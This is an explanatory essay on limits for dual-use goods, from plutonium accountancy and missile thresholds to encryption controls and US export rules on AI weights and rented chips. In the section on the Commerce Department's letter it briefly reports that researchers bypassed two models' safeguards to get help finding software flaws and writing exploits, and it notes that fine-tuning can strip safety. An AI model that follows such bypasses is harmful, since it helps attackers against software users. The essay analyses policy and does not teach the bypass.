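A dual-use good has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Examples include machine tools, chemicals and uranium. Governments have restricted trade in such goods for decades, mostly by requiring export licences. Some of these controls come close to setting a true upper bound on what a buyer or thief could do, because a physical material such as plutonium can be in only one place at a time and can't be copied. No test of a modified AI model has yet provided such a bound.

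### How much material a weapon needs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

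The limit holds because a chain reaction dies out if there is too little material, so even the best designer can't make a bomb from a gram of plutonium. By the IAEA's measure, a group with no more than 20 kg has enough for at most two weapons.

The 8 kg figure is less certain than the physics behind it. It includes an allowance for manufacturing losses, and critics have long argued that a skilled state could manage with less. Such quantities underlie the IAEA's detection goals, which its advisers presented as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and never as requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

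The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also sets limits by weight. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals in the treaty's strictest category, which have few peaceful uses, and may hold them only for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Plants that make common industrial chemicals that could also serve as weapons or their ingredients must declare production above 30 tonnes a year and are subject to inspection above 200 tonnes.

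Those quantities make sense for a war, in which an army uses up its stock and has to replace it, but not for every scenario. In 1995 a Japanese cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with far less than a tonne of nerve agent. A quantity limit therefore bounds only harms that need at least that quantity, so an assessor has to choose the harm before the limit.

### Counting the plutonium

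A quantity limit is of little use unless someone can tell how much material is missing. Nuclear inspectors use material accountancy, which resembles a shop's stocktaking. Over a set period, usually a year, the plant's operator calculates:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + material received − material sent out − closing stock**

For sealed items such as fuel rods, the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero. A plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid will almost never get exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. For a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, the IAEA expects a standard error of 1%.

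Suppose such a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium in a year. The standard error is then 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Even if nobody has taken anything, the accounts will be wrong by more than 8 kg in about one year out of three.

The inspectors therefore need an alarm level high enough to avoid constant false alarms. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the level is 1.65 standard errors, or about 13 kg. A real loss must exceed that level by another 1.65 standard errors to set off the alarm 95% of the time, so it must total 3.3 standard errors, or about 26 kg in this plant. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) derives the factor of 3.3 for the general case.

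| Plutonium actually missing | Chance that the accounts raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 26% |
| 16 kg | 64% |
| 24 kg | 91% |
| 26.4 kg | 95% |

A thief who took one significant quantity would go undetected in the accounts about three times out of four. Changing the alarm level doesn't solve this, because a level that caught an 8 kg loss 95% of the time would also set off the alarm in about 74% of the years in which nothing was missing. Inspectors may prefer fewer false alarms. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, put the usual level at two to three standard errors, which would raise the smallest loss caught 95% of the time to between 29 and 37 kg.

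Better measurement helps. To detect 8 kg reliably, the plant would need to cut its standard error to about 2.4 kg, or 0.3% of what it handles. Bonner and colleagues find that a plant of the same size with an error of 0.5% would still miss the goal, and they write that large plants in general cannot reach it. Closing the accounts more often makes a sudden large theft easier to spot, but earlier work they cite found that annual accounts can be better than monthly ones at revealing a loss spread over the year.

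The amount that could go missing undetected also grows with the size of the plant. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a 1990 estimate for the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan, which was still in start-up testing when he wrote. With a 1% measurement error and annual accounting, inspectors could be confident of detecting a loss only if it exceeded 246 kg, which is more than 30 significant quantities. Lyman was a critic of the plutonium industry, but the figure follows from the formula and the IAEA's standard for measurement error.

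### What inspectors do about the remainder

The method can miss a theft, but only up to a roughly known size. In the 800 kg plant, an inspector can't rule out a theft of 20 kg, but can say that a loss much larger than 26 kg would very probably have shown up. A security planner then has about three weapons' worth to protect by other means, such as seals, cameras and surprise visits, although Bonner and colleagues note that the chance of these measures detecting a theft is hard to quantify.

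Real shortfalls have been hard to interpret. By 1994, a fuel plant at Tokaimura in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, according to Lyman. Much of it had stuck to the equipment. The operator's instruments could measure these deposits only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that someone had taken a significant quantity. The operator eventually spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and reduced the shortfall to less than 10 kg.

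At the British plant Thorp, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The first warning came from the plant's material accounts, about eight months after the leak began. None of the plutonium had left the site. Apparent losses often have innocent explanations like this, so it is tempting to assume one the next time.

Another weakness of accountancy is that it covers only the material in the accounts. Burr and colleagues point out that international inspectors, unlike a plant's own security staff, have to allow for an operator who falsifies the records, so they remeasure a sample of the material. But they can't remeasure material that nobody has told them about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly near the sites they had been visiting. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress,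 concluded in its foreword to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that checking declared material had dealt with only part of the problem, and probably not the most important part.

The IAEA has since put more effort into finding undeclared sites. The Iraqi case shows that the 26 kg figure, even if calculated correctly, is an upper bound only when the inspectors know about all the plutonium.

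### The time it takes to make a weapon

Plutonium in a reactor's used fuel takes longer to make into a weapon than the same plutonium as pure metal. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium into finished metal parts takes 7 to 10 days if it starts as metal, one to three weeks if it starts as a pure compound, and one to three months if it starts in used fuel. The uranium that most nuclear power stations use would take 3 to 12 months.

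These estimates use worst-case assumptions. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built every necessary factory, tested the processes, and made and assembled all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. It adds no time for transport or final assembly. A real programme would probably be slower, but inspectors can't be sure how much of the preparation a state has done in secret.

Conversion time limits how quickly harm can follow a theft, because chemical processing and metalwork take time and used fuel is so radioactive that people have to handle it from behind heavy shielding. The IAEA has used conversion times to decide how often to inspect. Its traditional aim was to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month target leaves a gap, because a state could turn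 plutonium metal into weapon parts in well under a month.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran capped the country's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg and the number of centrifuges enriching it at about 5,000. US officials estimated that this would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough uranium for one weapon from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran exceeded both caps in the following years, so the extra time disappeared.

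How much a delay helps also depends on the response it allows. A government with several months' warning can negotiate, impose sanctions or threaten force. Lyman argues that such warning helps much less with terrorists, who don't respond to political pressure and may be hard to find once they have the material. A scenario with a terrorist holder should therefore rely more on preventing the theft than on the time after it.

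### Limits on performance

Other rules restrict what a single item can do. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries that began in 1987, governments refuse nearly all exports of rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders estimated that a simple nuclear warhead weighs about 500 kg and that a missile might have to travel 300 km in a small region of conflict.

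A rocket with a heavier load can't fly as far, because the same fuel has to accelerate more weight. An exporter could exploit this by quoting the range with an unusually heavy load, or the load over an unusually long distance. The regime's members therefore consider whether a buyer could trade range for load, or load for range. A missile advertised as carrying 400 kg for 400 km may still count if it could carry 500 kg for 300 km.

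Russia's export version of the Iskander missile has an advertised range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just below both limits. The threshold gave the manufacturer a design target. It still limits how far a buyer can strike with that missile, but not how many missiles the buyer can have.

Export controls on computers show how such a limit can fail. In 1996 the United States required a licence to export computers capable of more than 7 billion theoretical operations per second to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. By 2002 it had raised the threshold to 190 billion. Ordinary computers had become much faster, and buyers could link many permitted computers to do work that would otherwise have needed one above the threshold.

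A performance limit on each item bounds the buyer's total capability only when the items can't be combined. A hundred short-range missiles can't reach as far as one long-range missile, but a hundred small computers can often do the work of a large one. When items can be combined, the regulator also needs to limit quantity.

### Checks on the buyer

When a good has many legitimate uses, governments often allow the sale but control who gets it. An exporter may have to supply an end-use certificate, in which the buyer states what the good is for and promises not to pass it on. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires such certificates for some sales of industrial chemicals to countries outside the treaty. The United States also requires a licence for many goods not on any control list if the exporter knows the buyer intends them for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

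A certificate is only a promise, so officials sometimes visit the buyer before approving a sale or after delivery. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has given foreign governments 60 days to allow such a visit before it starts the process of restricting trade with the buyer.

These visits work because a large machine stays where it is installed, so an official can find it, read its serial number and see what it is making. Some makers of precision machine tools also fit a device that locks the machine if anyone moves it, and the owner then has to ask the manufacturer to unlock it. The machine also needs spare parts and repairs, so the seller has some influence over the owner for years.

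End-use checks fail when the stated buyer is a front. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai. In 2003, Western governments intercepted a cargo of these parts bound for Libya, but earlier shipments had got through. So end-use checks make misuse less likely and may reveal it sooner, but they don't put a firm upper limit on the harm.

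### Whether the buyer could get it elsewhere

All these limits are weaker if the buyer can go to another supplier. The term for this in US export rules is foreign availability. An item qualifies if the country concerned can actually get it from a source outside the United States, at comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. The government may then drop the control, although the president can keep it for national security reasons.

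Checking foreign availability shows whether a limit still has an effect, but doesn't itself limit anything. If a buyer can get an equally good machine from another country, refusing to sell the American one barely reduces the buyer's capability. The reasoning is the same as for marginal risk.

The quality and quantity conditions matter because a rival product may not be a real substitute. In a hypothetical case, a weapons programme needs 1,000 specialised pumps and the only foreign supplier can make 50 a year. Although the pumps are available abroad, an American refusal to supply them could still delay the programme by up to 20 years. Supply can also change quickly. North Korea never joined the missile regime and sold missiles to several countries, so the limits agreed by the regime's members only partly restricted what those buyers could get.

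For physical goods, the limit on harm usually depends on factories, which take years to build, so a regulator has time to notice a new supplier and decide what to do. Software, by contrast, can become available everywhere in a day.

### Export rules for information

Export controls have always covered more than physical objects. US rules cover software and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An engineer who emails controlled drawings abroad has exported them. Showing the drawings to a foreign colleague in an American office can also count as an export to the colleague's home country. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control, also covers information.

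Both sets of rules generally exempt basic research and information that is already public, because a licence requirement can't stop a buyer from reading a library book. The exemption also creates an odd incentive, since a company may need a licence to send a secret file to one foreign customer, while someone who is free to publish the same file for everyone may not. Governments later had to decide how far these rules should apply to AI weights.

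### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the US government classed most encryption software as a munition, because strong encryption would make it harder for American agencies to read other countries' messages.

The main limit was on the length of the key. Each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper has to try. Companies could readily export software with 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. In January 1997, a student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 ordinary workstations. The government later accepted 56-bit keys, of which there are about 65,000 times as many. A civil liberties group broke one in 56 hours in July 1998, with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Unlike the nuclear limits, this one was meant to keep foreign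 users' encryption weak enough for American agencies to break. As computers improved, other people could break it too.

Copying also undermined the control. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with much stronger encryption, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. US prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Printed books were exempt from the licence rules, so PGP's supporters also published its source code in print. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later version and rebuilt the program.

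In November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list. His order justified controlling encryption software by what the software could do, regardless of any information it might convey, and kept export controls even where comparable foreign products existed. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States.

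The government largely lifted the controls in January 2000, when it allowed the export of most consumer encryption after a review and of public source code after notice. American companies had been losing sales, online shopping needed strong encryption, and an appeals court panel had ruled in 1999 that the licence requirement for source code violated free speech. The court had withdrawn that ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

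While they lasted, the controls did lead many people abroad to use weak encryption, because it came with the standard export version of popular software. That may have helped American intelligence agencies monitor careless targets, but it put no upper limit on what a careful one could do, since a determined user could get PGP. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

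### Intrusion software

In December 2013, the Wassenaar states added controls on products used with "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to take data or run someone else's instructions. Several European companies had sold such products to governments that used them against journalists and dissidents.

The states controlled the systems that create intrusion software, deliver it and send it commands, but left the intrusion software itself off the list. The controlled systems were mostly software too. As a result, a company needed a licence to sell a police force the control centre for a spying operation, but someone crossing a border with an infected laptop didn't need one.

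The states also controlled the technology for developing intrusion software, and this control caused most of the trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often has to explain to its maker, who may be abroad, how an attacker could exploit it. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, it received more than 200 comments, nearly all critical. Security companies feared they would need thousands of licences to do ordinary defensive work.

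The department withdrew the proposal, and the United States reopened talks with its partners. In 2017 they exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

Licences could not deal with theft. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of files from Hacking Team, an Italian seller of such products, including its source code. Within days, criminals were using attacks from the files that exploited previously unknown flaws. Italy withdrew the company's general export licence the following year, which gave officials more say over its sales but had no effect on anyone who had already downloaded the files.

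### Digital weapon designs

In May 2013, the American group Defense Distributed published files for a largely 3D-printed pistol. Two days and more than 100,000 downloads later, the State Department told the group to take the files down because publishing them might count as exporting weapons data without a license. The group complied, but other websites already had copies.

Years of lawsuits followed. In 2018 the government agreed to let the group publish its files, but a federal judge blocked the agreement. US rules usually exempt public information, but since 2020 they have required a licence to post a file online if it is ready to load into a printer or machine tool that would make a gun or its main part. General descriptions and drawings of guns remain exempt. The boundary is similar to the one in Clinton's encryption order, because it depends on what a machine can do with the file.

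Regulators have been able to do more by controlling physical parts. In 2022, the US government began treating some gun parts kits as firearms, which required sellers to add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2025. Parts controls can also erode, because designers outside the United States have published plans for guns that use no regulated parts. For those guns, the remaining physical limits are mainly ammunition and the maker's skill.

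Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of relying on controls on materials after a design has leaked. Investigators found electronic plans for nuclear weapons on computers belonging to Swiss members of the Khan network. The Swiss government announced in 2008 that it had destroyed the files, but nobody could establish whether other copies survived. A buyer with the plans would still need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, and inspectors try to account for quantities of that size.

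Governments have taken a similar approach to some biological information. Scientists published the genetic sequence of smallpox in the 1990s, and nobody can withdraw it. Under World Health Organization rules, only two laboratories may hold more than 20% of the virus's actual DNA. The Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons, also restricts the more capable machines for making DNA. In 2021, the United States added some of the software that runs those machines to its control list.

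## How has export law treated AI weights?

The first US export control written for AI weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. The control exempted every model that anyone could already download. BIS, which licenses exports of dual-use goods, never enforced the rule, and in 2026 the government turned to limiting the use of hosted models and the rental of chips.

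### A licence to copy closed weights

BIS added entry 4E091 to its list of controlled items to cover the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) says the aim was to keep advanced models away from people who might use them for chemical or biological weapons, powerful cyber attacks or mass surveillance.

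By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token of training text. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. Meta's largest open model of 2024 was about that size.

Such a threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the number from its training plan before anyone has tested the model, and officials don't have to agree on which test scores are dangerous. But computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a dangerous model might stay below 10^26. Malicious fine-tuning also takes far less computing power than the original training, so it can make a model much more dangerous while barely changing the count.

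BIS excluded open weights because export rules already exempted most published information and because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. As with earlier controls on information, the exclusion gave companies an odd incentive to publish their weights, since doing so avoided the licence requirement.

Closed models less powerful than the best open ones were exempt too, even if their training had exceeded 10^26 operations. The reasoning resembles the older test of foreign availability. The exemption also let a foreign developer reduce the number of models subject to American controls by publishing a stronger one. If the rule had been in force when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, 4E091 might have covered only a few models.

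Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could send controlled weights to most places without a licence, but not to countries under a US arms embargo. BIS also extended the control to some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, so a developer couldn't avoid the control just by training the model in another country.

The licence requirement did nothing to stop theft, because thieves don't apply for licences. BIS addressed theft separately by setting security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad. This was a sensible response to the risk that a foreign data centre's operator or government might copy the weights. But an export rule largely didn't cover a developer's domestic storage, where an intruder could steal the same file.

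BIS limited the quantity of chips that could be exported. It would normally approve licences until a country had received its allocation, then normally refuse them. American and allied companies could get a general authorisation to build data centres in many countries, but had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. Officials could count chips against these limits, but the rule set no comparable limit on the number of copies of a model.

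### Why the government dropped the rule

Companies had 120 days from publication to comply with most of the rule, and a year for some of its security terms. In May 2025, shortly before the first deadline, the Trump administration told BIS officials not to enforce it. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

The government objected to the rule's burden on companies. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, reported that the government also objected to the rule demoting dozens of friendly countries to a second tier. Neither objection was specifically about weights. The control on weights was abandoned mainly because it was part of a much larger and more contentious rule about chips, so its abandonment is little evidence of whether it would have worked. BIS said it would formally rescind the rule,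 but 4E091 remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months.

### Access without a copy

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models without using 4E091. It sent the company an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular exporter that it needs a licence for particular items. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could make its Mythos and Fable models available to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign employees at its American offices.

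An American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. People using the method could get help finding unknown software flaws and writing attacks that exploited them. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

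The department treated a foreign customer's access to the model as an export, even though the customer only sent text and received text back, and no weights had left Anthropic's control. Officials were now trying to control who could use the developer's own copy of the weights, rather than who could receive a copy, as they had under the Diffusion Rule. 4E091 would have been a poor tool for this even if it had been enforced, because it applied to transfers of weights.

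On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could provide the model to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when the department lifted the controls on both models. HSF Kramer report that Anthropic had chosen to work with the government rather than challenge it in court. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect information on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to prepare for such orders.

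The letter barred only foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same method to get around the safeguards. The worldwide shutdown protected against both, but only because Anthropic had no quick way to bar foreigners alone. If it could have checked every user's nationality, Americans could have kept using the models with the weakness still in place.

### Was it legal to call access an export?

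According to Mayer Brown, the letter had two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a military intelligence regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

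Both grounds depend on the model being something that export law covers. A secret design for a missile engine easily counts as controlled technology, because someone needs it to build the engine. In Anthropic's case, the department didn't identify any item that someone would need Mythos or Fable to develop, produce or use. It might have argued that the models supplied information for making cyber weapons, but that argument would apply only to some of their answers, not to every use of them.

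The department also had to explain why remote access counted as an export when the customer received no copy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a legal alert from the firm Wiley, traces BIS's earlier position to 2009. Under that position, a company could let foreigners remotely use software hosted on an American server without exporting anything, provided they couldn't download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Kevin Wolf, the former official, drew the same distinction when he said that querying a model is not exporting it.

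Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Critics could reasonably cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power, but it is not decisive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to end a dispute about whether an agency already has it.

The worldwide scope of the order is harder to defend. The regulation on military intelligence concerns named countries, but the letter also applied to a lawyer in Canada. The government could reply that a foreign intelligence service can open accounts through front companies anywhere, as the resellers and fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's reports suggest. But an intelligence service that can hide its country might also be able to hide its users' nationality. The emerging-technology ground is not limited to particular countries, so the government would probably have relied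 mostly on it to justify a worldwide order.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada who had used Fable 5, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its legal powers. Congress has exempted export controls from much of the usual court review of agency decisions, so a challenger generally can't win just by showing that the government was careless or inconsistent. Because the department lifted the controls within days of the lawsuit, a court may never need to decide whether access to a hosted model can be an export.

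### A limit on rented chips

The government's next rule was about computing power. US law already barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on the same chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

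The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country.

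The measure of processing performance combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

**Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number**

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The aggregate is the sum of all the chips' scores, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a rounded figure of 750 H100 or H200 chips.

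That is small for frontier training. If 750 H100s ran at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, they would take almost 11 years to do the 10^26 operations at which 4E091 applied. A company that stays below the hardware threshold therefore couldn't train such a model in any useful time at one site. The Diffusion Rule had been looser in one respect, because it let companies export more than twice this amount of computing power without a licence as a low-volume order, though not to embargoed countries (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

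BIS counts the capacity in a single data centre or across "linked" ones, which share resources and workloads as one system, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by dividing a large job among connected buildings. The customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, although training a single model across them would be slow and awkward.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If an operator switches them to a restricted use, BIS counts the change as a transfer that needs authorisation, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

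Officials can't see from outside who is using a chip in a foreign data centre, so they rely heavily on the operator to identify its customers and their owners. If the operator won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. WilmerHale read the rule more strictly, as presuming that the exporter knows of a violation. These checks could catch an openly Chinese customer but are weaker against a front company with convincing papers.

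BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Diversion means the chips themselves reach someone who isn't allowed to have them, which is a different problem from renting. US agencies suspect that the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, could involve both. The company provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that investigators are examining whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China.

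### The same legal doubt about remote access

BIS had also advised earlier that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed the bill, but it hadn't become law when BIS issued the November rule. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

The rule still has a firmer legal basis than the June letter in at least one respect. Nobody disputes that a chip is a physical good whose export BIS can control, and the agency has long attached conditions to how buyers use such goods. The legal basis is weaker when BIS tells a foreign operator how it may use chips it lawfully imported years ago.

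BIS also claims that some rental arrangements have broken the rules since 2023, because an existing restriction applied when a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's account, describes BIS's claims about past arrangements as significant but contestable. A company that had relied on the agency's earlier advice could fairly object to being told three years later that its business had been illegal.

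### What became of 4E091

The November rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster and The National Law Review (2026) report that it removes 4E091. The National Law Review reports that it also ends the extension to foreign-made weights. Some chip controls remain, including the worldwide rule for certain foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

The United States therefore no longer has an export classification specifically for AI weights. An American developer may still need a licence to send its weights abroad, depending on who will receive them or what the recipient intends to do. The government could also send another letter like the one to Anthropic. But no general rule now requires a licence because a model is above a certain size, and the Diffusion Rule's security conditions are no longer available to cover weights stored in foreign data centres.

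This leaves the government with a numerical limit on rented chips but none on copies of closed weights. The choice is understandable because chips are easier to count and inspect. But the limit doesn't restrict someone who holds the weights and already has enough hardware, or who rents from a supplier that doesn't use American technology.

The European Union and China also control exports of some software and technology. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods covers electronic transfers, but generally exempts software and technology in the public domain. Its common control list had no entry for AI weights when the United States created its own, 4E091. In 2020, China added technology for personalised recommendations to the list of exports that need government permission, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm. That restriction hasn't prevented Chinese developers such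 as Moonshot from publishing the weights of their language models.

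## Which limits still hold when copying costs almost nothing?

Most limits on dual-use goods depend on scarcity. Someone who gives away a model's weights can keep a perfect copy, which is impossible with 8 kg of plutonium. Controls that count, track or recall an item therefore work badly when the item is a file. Limits on the other things a holder needs, such as chips, laboratory skills and time, work better, although some are loosening.

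### One copy is enough

A group needs only one complete copy of a model, from which it can make more, so there is no minimum quantity for an inspector to check, as there is with plutonium for a nuclear weapon. Kimi K3's file takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026), so it fits on an ordinary hard drive. It would take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. If every holder passed on one copy a week, a single copy would become more than 16,000 in 14 weeks.

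Stocktaking also fails, because nothing is missing after a thief copies a model. More accurate measurement, which helps detect missing plutonium, makes no difference here.

A developer can do better by limiting how much data leaves its machines. If the servers that store a 1.56-terabyte model can send out no more than 1 gigabyte a day, a thief using that connection would need 1,560 days, or more than four years, to copy the whole file. That holds if nobody can switch off the limit and the thief has no other route, such as carrying out a drive, though compressing the file first could shorten the theft. The method suits a model that only a few employees use, because a busy commercial service has to send its customers far more than a gigabyte of answers a day.

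Counting copies no longer limits misuse once a copy is outside the developer's control. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model can't trace a particular case of misuse to its source. A company that hosts a model can add a hidden watermark to the text or images it produces, which works a little like a serial number. Someone who runs the weights privately can leave the watermark out, or train it away if the developer built it into the weights.

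### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that each holder of a model independently has the same small chance, p, of causing a disaster. With N holders, the chance of at least one disaster is:

**Chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

If p is 1 in 100,000, the results are:

| Number of holders | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
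| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |

When a good is scarce, the number of possible holders is limited. If the world has enough of some material for ten weapons, a government can plan for at most ten holders of a weapon's worth, even if it knows little about who they would be. There is no comparable limit on how many people can hold a copy of a file. With 10,000 holders, keeping the total risk at 0.01% would require each holder's chance of causing a disaster to be no more than 1 in 100 million. An assessor could never confirm a figure that low by observation, because supporting it at 95% confidence would take about 300 million cases without a disaster.

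For a given number of holders, the total risk depends roughly on the average risk per holder, so it can be high even if nearly all of them are honest. If 9,999 of the 10,000 would never do any harm and the remaining one has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the total is 10%, almost the same as before. The average may fall as a model spreads, though, because the people most eager to misuse it may be among the first to download it. In that case, going from 10,000 holders to 100,000 would add less risk than the table shows.

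The assumption of independence also matters, because all the copies share the same abilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model makes the disaster possible, and that if it does, each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it. Each holder's overall chance is still 1 in 100,000. With 10,000 holders, the chance that at least one causes the disaster is now 6.3%, and it can't exceed 10% however many people get the file.

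This is a good argument for testing capability before release. A developer can't limit how many people hold a published model, but it can learn more about the capability they all share. If a test could bring the 10% down to 1%, the total risk would stay below 1% for any number of holders. Tests so far, such as OpenAI's on gpt-oss, support that kind of conclusion only for attackers no better than the testers, so more uncertainty remains than one would like.

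### The NSA's hacking tools and WannaCry

A leak of government software shows what can happen when a dangerous file goes from one holder to everyone. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing hacking tools that experts traced to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The group tried to auction some of them but attracted almost no bids. On 14 April 2017, it published a collection that included EternalBlue, which breaks into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files.

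On 12 May, someone released WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files and demanded $300 to unlock them. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers without human help, and within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the trusts that run public hospitals. Officials estimated that the health service cancelled 19,000 appointments, and they later put the cost at £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

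Six weeks after WannaCry, a more destructive program called NotPetya used the same tool. The two governments attributed NotPetya to the Russian military, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used its EternalBlue exploit for more than five years before it leaked. The public saw no disaster from it in that time, but four weeks after it was published, it was used in the WannaCry ransomware attack. EternalBlue was no more powerful than before, but people with less restraint could now use it without the skill to build it or break into the NSA. An inventory at the NSA would have shown nothing missing, and a recall would have been useless.

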